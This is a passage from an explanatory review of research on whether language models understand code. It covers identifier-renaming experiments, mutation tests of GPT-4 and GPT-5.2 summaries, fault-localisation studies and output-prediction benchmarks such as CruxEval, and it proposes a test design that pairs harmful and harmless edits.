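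### Summaries of renamed classes

The most thorough test of renaming used larger models and a different scoring method. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) took programs from two collections. ClassEval contains Python classes, which bundle data with the functions (called methods) that work on it. The names in this code are descriptive, with a median length of about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems, where names like `a` and `n` are normal and the median length is about two characters.

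GPT-4o marked each summary, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average mark before → after renaming | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes (ClassEval) | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Single methods (ClassEval) | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Contest solutions (LiveCodeBench) | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

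The paper's text and table disagree on two figures for renamed contest code. The text gives Llama 4 Maverick 80.2, which doesn't match the table, and puts the average fall at less than three points, while the table's figures give an average of 3.35. The 80.2 probably explains both discrepancies, since using it would reduce the average fall to 2.85. The figures here come from the table.

One of the ClassEval programs implements Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. After the renaming, it went line by line, describing updates to a grid and increases in neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game. The contest solutions had few informative names to begin with. One of them turns a string into a palindrome by comparing each letter with its counterpart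 at the other end, and the models' summaries of it were the same before and after the variables were renamed.

The meaning of the falls depends partly on how GPT-4o marked the summaries. The paper describes a rubric with five qualities, including faithfulness to the code, but under its published prompt GPT-4o gives a single mark for how well a summary matches a reference description. A summary gets full marks only if it means the same as the reference. A reference for `apply_discount` would mention prices and a discount, so the accurate summary "Adds up a list of numbers, reducing each number above a threshold by 10%" would lose marks. Some of the fall on ClassEval must come from accurate summaries losing marks in this way. GPT-4o also marked its own summaries, which may have raised its scores, but they still fell the most steeply of the four.

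### Predicting outputs without the names

A model that works from the code should predict a program's output equally well after the names in the program are changed. In a first experiment by Le and colleagues, the share of correct predictions fell after renaming from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

They then tried four kinds of renaming on 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, picked for their many branches. The prompt told the models to simulate the program step by step. The table shows how each kind might change the first line of `apply_discount` and gives the percentage of first-attempt predictions that were correct. Each percentage is a simple average of the paper's results for the same four models.

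| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `apply_discount(prices, limit)` | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Neutral placeholders | `method1(var1, var2)` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike strings | `lIIlI(lIlII, lIIII)` | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from an unrelated field | `adrenaline(insulin, glucagon)` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading names | `count_late_orders(orders, deadline)` | 81.1 | 87.2 |

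The look-alike strings lowered performance by far the most. They don't misdescribe the program, but they are easy to mix up, and a person tracing the code would have the same trouble. Much of the fall in the third row therefore probably came from the models losing track of which variable is which, much as Code World Model lost its place among dozens of nearly identical lines. Misleading names should have had the largest effect if the models had relied on the meaning of names, but they had the smallest effect on the contest code and about the same effect as neutral placeholders on ClassEval.

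The effect varied between models. Look-alike names lowered DeepSeek V3's score on ClassEval from 90.0% to 69.3%, while Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly with neutral placeholders. With only 37 classes, each class counts for 2.7 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Memorisation explains some of the remaining drop in scores. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct outputs differed from those in the published data, and counted how often a model gave the old output anyway. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o did so 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With misleading names, the counts fell to 2 and 3. For example, a model that had seen a test of `apply_discount` with the answer 238 might still answer 238 after the prices changed, but would be less likely to if the function had been renamed. The original names appear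 to have helped the models recall answers, which made their scores on the original code somewhat too high. The drop after renaming therefore overstates any loss of real ability.

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of how a name can change the way a model arrives at its answer. A short Java program calculates the number of ways to choose 2 things from 3. When the method was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognised the formula, applied it and answered 3. Rong and colleagues then hid the name and added lines that do nothing. This time the model dismissed the useless lines one by one, followed the loop and answered 3 again. The same model, given essentially the same program, worked first as the pattern-completion reading predicts and then as understanding predicts.

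Obfuscating Java programs lowered the accuracy of four small open models by 6 to 12 points on true-or-false questions about what the programs return. These results combine renaming with useless code, extra function calls and rearranged control flow, so they don't isolate the effect of names. The researchers also used a simple program to find which parts of the code could affect the output, and made the models give those parts more weight as they generated their answers. This often brought accuracy back to roughly its level on the original code. The models had not been retrained, so they still had at least some of the ability they seemed to lose under obfuscation.

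### Fifty students and seven small models

These results would be only weak evidence against models if people had the same difficulties. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of twelve short functions in 75 minutes, using pencil and paper. The functions came from a pool of twenty, half in Python and half in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Each appeared in one of five forms. Besides renaming, the researchers used control-flow flattening, which cuts a function into pieces and adds code to decide which piece runs next.

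*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven open models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same twenty functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the three best models.

| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
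| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |

None of the other four models scored above 14%. Neutral names barely lowered the scores of the two strongest models, but misleading names lowered them by 11 or 12 points. In *When Names Disappear*, much larger models handled misleading names fairly well, so small models may simply be easier to mislead.

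Renaming seems to have hardly affected the students, but their figures are less reliable than they look. Even in the "original" functions, the researchers had replaced the function's name with `myFunct`, so the students never saw the most useful name. The averages also combine opposite trends, since neutral names took the students from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but from 38% to 53% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names had encouraged hasty guesses. But each of these figures is based on only 47 to 67 answers, and the two languages used different functions, so chance could explain much of the difference. Even the overall 40.5% has a 95% interval of about 32% to 49%, if the answers are treated as independent.

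The students spent an average of 140 seconds on an original function and about a minute more on an obfuscated one. When the names were misleading, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, whereas for most other forms the reverse was true. Perhaps the students who answered quickly trusted the names, while the slower ones traced the values. In a separate set of problems, the models also wrote slightly more before a correct answer when the code was harder, averaging 911 tokens on original code and 976 on flattened code.

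Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also examined whether models and students found the same items difficult. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups put the items in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning-tuned models, which were trained to write out their reasoning before answering, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. This is some evidence that the reasoning-tuned models have more trouble working through code in the same places people do. It isn't strong evidence, because the highest correlation, 0.47, was for Phi-4 Mini, which got at most 6% of the answers right, and so few correct answers can't show much about how a model reads code.

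The low scores are also partly due to the prompts. Each figure is an average over 21 kinds of prompt, some of which discouraged reasoning or cut it off after 50 tokens. Phi-4 Mini got none of the original functions right when it was simply asked for the output, but 65% when it was given a worked example and told to simulate each line.

The paper's "experts" were undergraduates who reported more than a year's experience of the language. Their accuracy rose from 40% on the original code to 56% with misleading names, and no model improved like this. But the 56% fits 15 correct answers out of 27, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 72%. The comparison doesn't show how professional programmers would do or, since all the models were small, how a leading model would do.

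### A stronger model and wrong names

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026. The main program was a JavaScript simulation that lays out a network of points by having them push one another apart. The altered version called the force that pushes points apart `attraction` and the factor that slows them down `amplification`.

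As long as the code was readable, the model corrected the wrong names, for example by working out from the signs in the arithmetic which way a force acted. It also dismissed false comments. Each of these exploratory tests was run only once, but they suggest that a strong model can do what the small ones often couldn't.

The more surprising result came after heavy obfuscation, which flattened the code and stored its names in encoded form. In every baseline run, the model decoded the wrong names and put them back when asked to restore the program to readable code. Yet in 15 of 17 runs where a wrong name survived, the model's comments described the operation correctly. For example, the restored code might have a variable called `attraction` next to a comment about the strength of the repulsion. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any of 12 runs.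 Asking it to write a fresh version of the program mostly removed the wrong names.

So a wrong name in a model's output doesn't prove that the model has misread the code. Someone restoring a damaged document might keep the original wording, mistakes included, and an instruction to restore code can reasonably be taken the same way. Still, a reader who saw only the names would get the force backwards. One person ran this case study on two programs, scored the comments and knew which names were false, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as general rates. It does show why a test should score a model's description of behaviour separately from the names it uses.

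### Losing the purpose and losing the behaviour

Names often record a purpose that appears nowhere else in the program. Even an expert Python programmer couldn't tell from `f(a, b)` that the code was written for a shop. So when a model gets worse at stating purpose after renaming, part of the loss would affect any reader, and that part isn't evidence that the model failed to follow the code.

This doesn't explain the whole drop on ClassEval. The Minesweeper code still has a grid, hidden mines, a count of the mines next to each square and a check for whether the player has won, so someone who knew the game could recognise it without the names. The four models also started within 1.5 points of one another and finished 18 points apart. If the missing information had been only in the names, all four should have lost about the same amount. DeepSeek V3 evidently recovered information from the structure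 that GPT-4o did not.

The drop in accuracy at predicting outputs is harder to excuse, because renaming changes nothing that the output depends on. Some of the drop occurs because the new names are easy to confuse, or because the models no longer recognise code they had memorised. But the models also used names as a shortcut, sometimes instead of working through the code.

With neutral placeholders, the four larger models still correctly predicted 81% of outputs on ClassEval and 83% on LiveCodeBench, for programs with many branches. A model that relied on names alone would have had almost no information to use, so these results rule out the simplest version of the sceptical view, at least for programs of this length. A 3,000-line program has far more variables to distinguish, though it also offers more clues. In *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), open models that saw a single method sometimes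 failed to detect that an obfuscator had scrambled its names, and they generally did better with more of the surrounding code.

Whatever the new names are, renaming leaves the structure of the code unchanged, so a model may still find the code familiar. Many contest solutions, for example, follow standard algorithms that a model could recognise from the arrangement of loops and comparisons. A model could describe `f` correctly because the function resembles many other sums with a threshold, without having checked whether the reduction applies above or below the threshold.

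## Changing what the program does

Reversing the comparison can show whether a model has checked it. With `<` in place of `>`, `apply_discount` returns 237 instead of 238, but every name in the code still fits. A good summary has to change after this edit, whereas after renaming it should describe the same behaviour as before.

An edit like this is a mutation, a small change that alters a program's behaviour. Software testers plant mutations in correct programs to see whether the programs' tests detect them. Researchers who study summaries also plant mutations, but they look for the change in the model's description.

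### Twelve programs and 324 edits

The most direct test of this kind is by Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They used three kinds of mutation, shown here on `apply_discount` with the usual prices and limit:

| Kind | What it does | Example | Result (originally 238) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Removes, repeats or moves a line | Repeat the line that applies the discount | 227.2 |
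| Value | Changes a constant or parameter | 0.8 in place of 0.9 | 226 |
| Decision | Changes an arithmetic or logical operator | `<` in place of `>` | 237 |

The researchers asked the model to explain each original program in plain English, then did the same for each mutated version in a fresh session, so the model never saw both. A person then compared the two summaries, and the model passed if that person could tell from them what had changed in the code. The researchers considered rebuilding the code from each summary and running it, but feared that rebuilding errors would obscure such small changes.

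The researchers made 624 of these comparisons, using 62 programs. The first 324 used 12 Python programs, three at each of four levels of complexity, that GPT-4 had largely written, with manual edits. Each program had 27 mutants, with the mutations spread over its beginning, middle and end. Two of the researchers rated every pair of summaries independently and agreed on 96.6% of them.

| Type of program | Mutations that showed in GPT-4's summaries |
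|---|---|
| A single function | 76.5% |
| A single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with several threads (parts that run at the same time) | 17.3% |

Across all the programs, neither the position nor the kind of mutation made a detectable difference. In the two middle rows of the table, however, GPT-4's summaries reflected 48% of changed values but only 15% to 33% of the other changes.

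The more complex programs were also longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of length. The mutations that GPT-4's summaries reflected were in programs with a median length of 60 lines, compared with 116 lines for those they missed. Each percentage also comes from 81 mutants of just three programs. These mutants are not independent trials, because one unusually confusing program would affect 27 of them.

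### Merge sort and the heap

Merge sort orders a list by cutting it in half, sorting each half in the same way and merging the results. It splits only lists with more than one element. Khatib and colleagues changed this condition to "more than two", and GPT-4 gave the new number in its summary. In another version, they changed the line that finds the middle of the list to divide the length by 3 instead of 2, and GPT-4 called this a mistake.

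GPT-4 did worse when the first test was reversed, so that the function did nothing to any list with elements in it. It still wrote that the function checks for a length greater than 1. In a fourth version, the line that moves an index forward during the merge was deleted, but GPT-4 still described the index as moving forward.

Another program used a heap that keeps its smallest element at the front. Its function `get_min` returned the first element, and the mutated version returned the last. GPT-4 described both as returning the smallest. The name may have misled it, as names misled the older models that Sontakke and colleagues tested. Mutations often make accurate names misleading, so a failure may mean that the model relied on the name, on how the algorithm usually works, or on both. Text inside the program had a similar effect. One function listed customers' wallet balances. The mutated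 version printed their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 still described it as printing balances.

In all these failures, GPT-4 described what such a program normally does. Other summaries failed because they were too general for the mutation to affect them. One program contained a function called `find`, which follows an item's chain of parents to the root of its group and returns that root. Khatib and colleagues deleted the returned value, which would cause an error elsewhere. GPT-4's summaries of the two versions were almost the same, and neither mentioned what the function returns. The researchers count both summaries as accurate, which is generous to the second because the changed function no longer gives the root to the code that calls it.

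### Human-written programs and a newer model

GPT-4 had mostly written the earlier programs, so its summaries might have described its own habits. The researchers therefore picked 50 programs at random from Less Basic Python Problems. People with experience of competitive programming created this collection, writing the problems from scratch or taking them from sources that weren't public, and checked it for overlap with existing training data. The researchers applied one mutation of each kind to each program, and had GPT-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summarise all the versions.

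| Kind of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Khatib and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher score here, 49.3% against an average of 38.9% on the first set, mainly to the simpler structure of the human-written programs, most of which are single functions. A fairer comparison is with single functions in the first set, where GPT-4 got 76.5%, so it did much worse on code by people than on code it had helped to write. The human-written problems may also have been harder.

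GPT-5.2's improvement is too large to be explained by sampling error. If the 150 mutations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 79% to 90%. The paper describes the improvement as 14 months of progress because it dates GPT-5.2 to January 2025, but OpenAI released the model in December 2025, about 25 months after the version of GPT-4 in the test.

One researcher rated all the summaries in this part of the study. Khatib and colleagues argue that any bias would have affected both models equally, but that holds only if the rater couldn't tell which model had written which summary. Still, a moderate bias could hardly explain a 36-point gap. On short programs, GPT-5.2 usually described the code it was given, even when it differed from the normal version. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models simply attach the usual description to a familiar-looking program.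 Khatib and colleagues nevertheless maintain that language models inherently don't understand code because they are trained to predict tokens, but their results don't depend on that argument or support it.

### What the scores count

A true but general summary counts as a failure in this test, which matters most for long programs. A good programmer explaining 116 lines in plain English would leave out most of the operators, and so would often not mention a single changed one. The fall from 76.5% to 17.3% therefore partly measures how much a summary leaves out. Only the false descriptions are good evidence that GPT-4 was completing a pattern, and the paper does not count them separately from the vague ones.

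The test is also lenient because a summary passes if it repeats the altered line in English. GPT-4 passed by writing that merge sort checks for a length greater than 2. Passing didn't require working out that the function would now leave `[2, 1]` unsorted.

The study also includes no harmless edits, so it cannot measure false alarms. In more than 48% of the summaries that reflected a mutation, GPT-5.2 used expressions such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". A model that tends to suspect faults will catch more mutations, but it may also report faults in correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume it was defective even when it met its requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also reports systematic overcorrection when models judge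 whether code does what it should.

Khatib and colleagues' rule offers some protection against this, since the rater had to identify the actual change. But nobody knows how often GPT-5.2 would have described a change in behaviour when there was none.

GPT-5.2 also did not summarise any of the longer programs on which GPT-4 had done so badly. The researchers expect that its performance would drop on them too, though by less than GPT-4's. Results from a related task support this expectation. *STMutants* (2026) tested whether models could detect mutations in programs for industrial controllers, which read sensors and operate machinery in repeated cycles. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each detected 86.1%. Their accuracy dropped considerably on programs with many branches, or where the effect of a fault depended on what had happened in earlier cycles. Neither study tested programs close to 3,000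 lines long.

### Spotting a departure or following the logic

Khatib and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may have succeeded by recognising departures from standard algorithms rather than by deep reasoning. Solutions to competitive programming problems mostly follow such algorithms, so a mutation tends to make them look wrong. GPT-4's objection that the merge sort code divided the length by 3 when it should have divided by 2 could be an example. The sentence that the researchers quote doesn't mention what would happen as a result. In the usual form of the algorithm, a function given a list of two elements would keep calling itself until Python stopped it, because 2 divided by 3 rounds down to 0 and the list is split into an empty list and a copy of itself.

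A model still has to read the line to recognise that it departs from the standard version, and recognising this is useful to a programmer. It would be much less useful in a program that follows a shop's own rules, because such a program has no standard version.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how odd an edit looks independently of whether it changes the behaviour. Here are four edits to merge sort that would do this:

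| Edit | Does it look odd? | Does the behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the two halves | No | No |
| Reverse the comparison in the merge, so that the largest element comes first | No, many programs sort this way | Yes |
| Cut the list at `(len(arr) + 2) // 3` | Yes | No, it still sorts correctly |
| Cut the list at `len(arr) // 3` | Yes | Yes, it never finishes a list of two or more |

A model that only detected departures would report a fault after each of the last two edits and might overlook the reversed order. A model that followed the logic would report the reversed order and the endless repetition, and explain that the other odd-looking cut is harmless. Most of the mutations to well-known algorithms in Khatib and colleagues' study resemble the last row, where the two explanations make the same prediction.

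An older experiment varied familiarity in this way, though with models writing code instead of summarising it. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to programming problems and edited them without changing their behaviour. They cut the original and edited versions at the same point, had a model complete both, and tested the results. One edit replaced a condition with its opposite, so the two branches below it had to swap places. For example, if the original applies a discount under `if price > limit:`, the edited version should leave the price alone under `if price <= limit:` and apply the discount under `else`.

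Averaged over the problems, this edit changed the outcome of the tests in 16% to 33% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. The researchers also counted how often each operator appeared in the training data of one model, StarCoder, and found that `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered StarCoder's success by 16.9%, while the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. Both replacements pose the same logical problem, so a model that worked from the logic should have handled both about equally well. The other two pairs of operators showed the same tendency. This is good evidence that StarCoder relied on familiar forms, but all ten models that Hooda and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier.

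More recent studies have changed the rules of the language itself. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models received a language's formal rules and had to apply them to programs. The ordinary rules helped several models, but their accuracy fell sharply when the rules gave familiar symbols new meanings, as if `+` stood for subtraction. The open models in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) did especially badly when keywords swapped meanings. These results show that what a model learned in training can override the rules it is given. However, a human programmer would also make mistakes if `+` meant subtraction, and the results are weaker evidence about ordinary code, where the usual meanings are correct.

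### Finding the same fault twice

A summary should also stay the same when the program's behaviour does, and harmless edits test this. The largest experiment with such edits is about finding faults. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, started with 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a description of what it should do. They planted a fault on one line, such as a swapped operator or a loop that stops one step early, and asked a model which line was wrong. Whenever the model found the fault, they made harmless edits and asked again in a new session. They gave ten models 750,013 of these tasks, on programs averaging 250 lines.

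After the harmless edits, the models failed to find 78% of the faults they had previously found. They found 29% of the faults again when the edits introduced misleading variable names, 26% with misleading comments, and 20% with dead code, meaning lines that never run or have no effect. Simply reordering the functions in Java programs lowered accuracy by 83%.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a fault in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. It correctly identified a loop that stopped too early. After the researchers gave a function and a variable misleading names and added a false comment, the model picked a different line.

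The 78% probably overstates how much the edits mattered, because Haroon and colleagues do not report retesting the models on the unedited programs. A model with an even chance of naming the right line on each attempt would find about half of the faults. If it were asked again about only those faults, with nothing changed, it would miss about half of them. Most of the models' first-round scores were below 40%, so luck could account for a large part of the loss, unless their answers were fully repeatable.

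This problem has less effect on comparisons between different numbers of edits. In Python, the models found 42.9% of the faults again after one edit and 29.3% after eight. In Java, the figures were 15.8% and 8.6%. The extra edits harmed the models' performance, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Khatib and colleagues found no such effect on GPT-4's summaries, but most of their programs were shorter. If the pattern continues in longer programs, a summary of a 3,000-line program could be much more reliable about the beginning than the end.

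### Harmless and behaviour-changing edits together

In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) used a framework called EMPICA to test how models' summaries respond to harmless edits and to edits that change a program's behaviour. They had four models write solutions to 164 programming problems, edited the solutions, and asked the same models to summarise the original and edited versions. They then turned each summary into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and used these lists to score the similarity of each pair of summaries from 0 to 1. The summaries were about 0.9 similar after harmless edits, as they should have been, but they were also about 0.9 similar after edits that changed the behaviour.

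One of the programs checked whether a number was prime. The researchers negated both of its conditions, so it returned false for every number from 2 upwards. Code Llama still described it as a function that checks for prime numbers.

The average similarity is weaker evidence than this example. Like a count of shared words, it would hardly change if "above" were replaced with "below" in a summary, so a model that had updated its summary perfectly could have scored 0.9. Renaming the variables changed DeepSeek-Coder's summaries by 0.12 for Java and 0.15 for Python, while negating a condition changed them by only 0.06 and 0.05. That difference may not mean the model missed the change in what the code does, because summaries often mention variables by name, and renaming can alter many words in a summary without altering its account of the code's behaviour. These models, too, are far behind those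 of late 2026.

A better test would keep EMPICA's pairing of edits and have people read the summaries, as Khatib and colleagues did. Crupi and colleagues built suitable material for their study of models as judges of code, where they paired 332 correct functions with both a mutation and a harmless rewriting. For summaries, the test could work like this:

1. Choose programs that the model hasn't seen, with lengths from a few lines to 3,000.
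2. Make two edits to separate copies of each program, one that changes its behaviour and one that doesn't, and run both copies on many inputs to check.
3. Ask for a summary of the original and of each edited copy, all in separate sessions. Then ask for a second summary of the original, to see how much summaries vary by chance.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which version is which compare each of the later summaries with the first, and write down any change in behaviour that they imply.
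5. Report the hit rate, which is the share of mutations that the rater could describe correctly, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless edits after which the summaries implied a change.

The two edits should look as alike as possible. In `apply_discount`, replacing `price > limit` with `price < limit` reverses the condition, while replacing it with `limit < price` leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Both edits put a `<` in the same line, so a model can't tell them apart by detecting the new symbol. Some of the harmless edits should also depend on other lines. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined cases where models misjudged whether an edit was harmless, and in 32 of them the model had failed to account for a constraint that earlier statements placed on a variable.

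The next table uses invented figures for 200 programs, each with one edit of each kind, to show why both rates matter. The last column gives the proportion of reported changes that would be real if only one edit in ten changed a program's behaviour.

| Model (invented) | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | Reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 of 200 (85%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 points | 65% |
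| B | 170 of 200 (85%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 30 points | 15% |
| C | 100 of 200 (50%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 points | 74% |

B describes changes after more than half of the harmless edits, so a maintainer would soon learn to ignore it. C misses many changes, but when its summary implies a change, there usually is one. If the test used only mutations, A and B would look equally good and C would look much worse.

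The rater should also record whether each missed mutation made the summary false or changed something the summary didn't mention. In the second case, the researchers can ask the model about the altered line, for example which prices now get the discount. A correct answer would suggest that the model could follow the line and had left it out for brevity.

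## Asking what the program returns, on code the model cannot remember

When a model describes which prices get the discount, someone has to judge whether the description is correct. Output prediction removes that step, because the researcher can run the program and compare its output with the model's answer.

A model asked for an output must give a specific value that is either right or wrong, so it can't pass with a vague answer like the description that passed as a summary of all four discount functions. But a correct value covers only one input and doesn't show what the function is for, so the test complements a summary rather than replacing it.

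### Tracing the function and choosing the input

Here is everything that happens when `apply_discount` runs on the prices 50, 100 and 120 with a limit of 100:

| Line that runs | `price` afterwards | `total` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | | 0 |
| `for price in prices:` | 50 | 0 |
| `if price > limit:` (false) | 50 | 0 |
| `total = total + price` | 50 | 50 |
| `for price in prices:` | 100 | 50 |
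| `if price > limit:` (false) | 100 | 50 |
| `total = total + price` | 100 | 150 |
| `for price in prices:` | 120 | 150 |
| `if price > limit:` (true) | 120 | 150 |
| `price = price * 0.9` | 108 | 150 |
| `total = total + price` | 108 | 258 |
| `for price in prices:` (no prices left) | 108 | 258 |
| `return total` | 108 | 258 |

The sixth row matters most. If the code said `>=` instead of `>`, the price of 100 would also earn the discount, and the function would return 248. With the usual prices of 50, 120 and 80, both versions return the same result, because none of those prices equals the limit. The next table compares the two inputs on five versions of the function.

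| What the function discounts, with a limit of 100 | 50, 120, 80 | 50, 100, 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices above the limit (the actual code) | 238 | 258 |
| Prices at or above the limit | 238 | 248 |
| Prices below the limit | 237 | 265 |
| Only the part of each price above the limit | 248 | 268 |
| The whole bill, once it passes the limit | 225 | 243 |

A model that answers 238 for the usual prices may have misread the comparison, but an answer of 258 for the other three prices rules out every alternative in the table. The range of possible answers matters too, since a model that guesses will be right about half the time if the function returns only `True` or `False`.

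In each of the 445 items in *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts which lines run for a given input, then changes the input so that a skipped branch runs. For example, with prices of 50 and 80 and a limit of 100, `apply_discount` never reaches the discount, so a model could raise the 80 to 120 or lower the limit to 60. Any input that works counts as correct, so there is no single answer to memorise.

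The researchers tested 13 models and found that doing well on either half did not guarantee doing well on both. Some of this is expected even if combining the halves takes no further ability, because a model that got each half right 80% of the time, independently, would get both right only 64% of the time.

### Short functions

The best-known test of output prediction is CruxEval, on which Meta also measured its Code World Model. For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had another Meta model, Code Llama 34B, write about 102,000 Python functions with inputs. They filtered out functions that needed heavy calculation and picked 800 of the rest at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. The filter would have removed `apply_discount` because that function multiplies by 0.9. Gu and colleagues believe, but did not measure, that a good programmer could solve each problem in about a minute without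 taking notes.

GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and about 82% when it wrote out its steps first. One of its immediate answers shows how asking for a return value can reveal an error that would be missed in a summary. The function removes any `a`s from the end of a string, and then any `e`s. The input was `xxxxaaee`. When the function looks for `a`s, the string ends in `e`, so it removes none. It then removes the two `e`s and returns `xxxxaa`. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`. "Removes `a`s and `e`s from the end of a string" sounds like a good summary of this function, but anyone who relied on it would probably make the same mistake.

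GPT-4 still made some very simple errors when it wrote out the steps. It was wrong in all ten attempts on 54 of the functions. One of these functions checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1,000, and GPT-4 answered as though 6,173 did. The test is now largely too easy for newer models, including Code World Model.

### Longer runs and values along the way

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder material, a set of 371 Python and C++ programs that were mostly solutions to programming contests. In each of 400 cases, the models had to predict the final output for two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. For the longer run, they also had to predict the values of several variables partway through a loop and again just after it. The models had no tools.

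One program counts certain stretches of a string of 0s and 1s. The short input has five characters and the long one has 1,002. The program returns 251,502 for the long input.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models, first with reasoning turned off and then with it set to high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means OpenAI's minimal setting, so that model may still have reasoned a little.

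| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 46.2 → 93.0 | 19.2 → 91.5 | 12.2 → 82.0 |
| Final output, longer run | 32.9 → 77.0 | 14.5 → 71.0 | 13.0 → 44.2 |
| Values partway through the loop | 7.8 → 65.5 | 0.2 → 52.8 | 0.0 → 16.5 |
| Values just after the loop | 12.6 → 63.5 | 0.5 → 39.8 | 0.0 → 14.5 |

Models predict what a program returns far more accurately when they reason before answering. A strong 2026 model that answers almost immediately gets fewer than half of the short runs right, and a user who asks for a quick summary may be getting one written with similarly little reasoning.

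The fall from the first row to the second is also large. With reasoning set to high, the four models that Chen and colleagues tested in that setting went from right to wrong on 339 Python cases when the input got longer but the code stayed the same, and from wrong to right on 26. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also led to larger numbers and sometimes to different branches. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because the model has to give several values in a fixed format, and one slip makes the whole answer wrong.

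A model that works through code should make more mistakes when there is more to work through. Chen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps each program ran and the data it held. After controlling for the model and the kind of task, they found that neither count clearly predicted errors. However, controlling for the kind of task removes the difference between short and longer runs, where most of any effect would appear, so this is weaker evidence against working through the code than it seems. The number of branches in the source code did not consistently predict errors either.

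Thirty of the cases used a single function from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and every other model and setting scored zero. One function can't represent library code in general, but this one has far more branches than most of the contest programs, and a 3,000-line program may well contain something like it. So a score of 93% on short contest runs shouldn't be taken as a model's accuracy on everyday software.

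### Whether working on paper is understanding

A sceptic can object that written steps are only bookkeeping, which a script could do, as Reid and Vempala point out.

However, people also work on paper, as the undergraduates in Nguyen and colleagues' study did. We wouldn't say that a student who wrote down the running total understood the function less than one who kept it in mind. Written steps are a fair way for a model to reach an answer, provided it uses them to get there and doesn't guess the answer and then add plausible steps.

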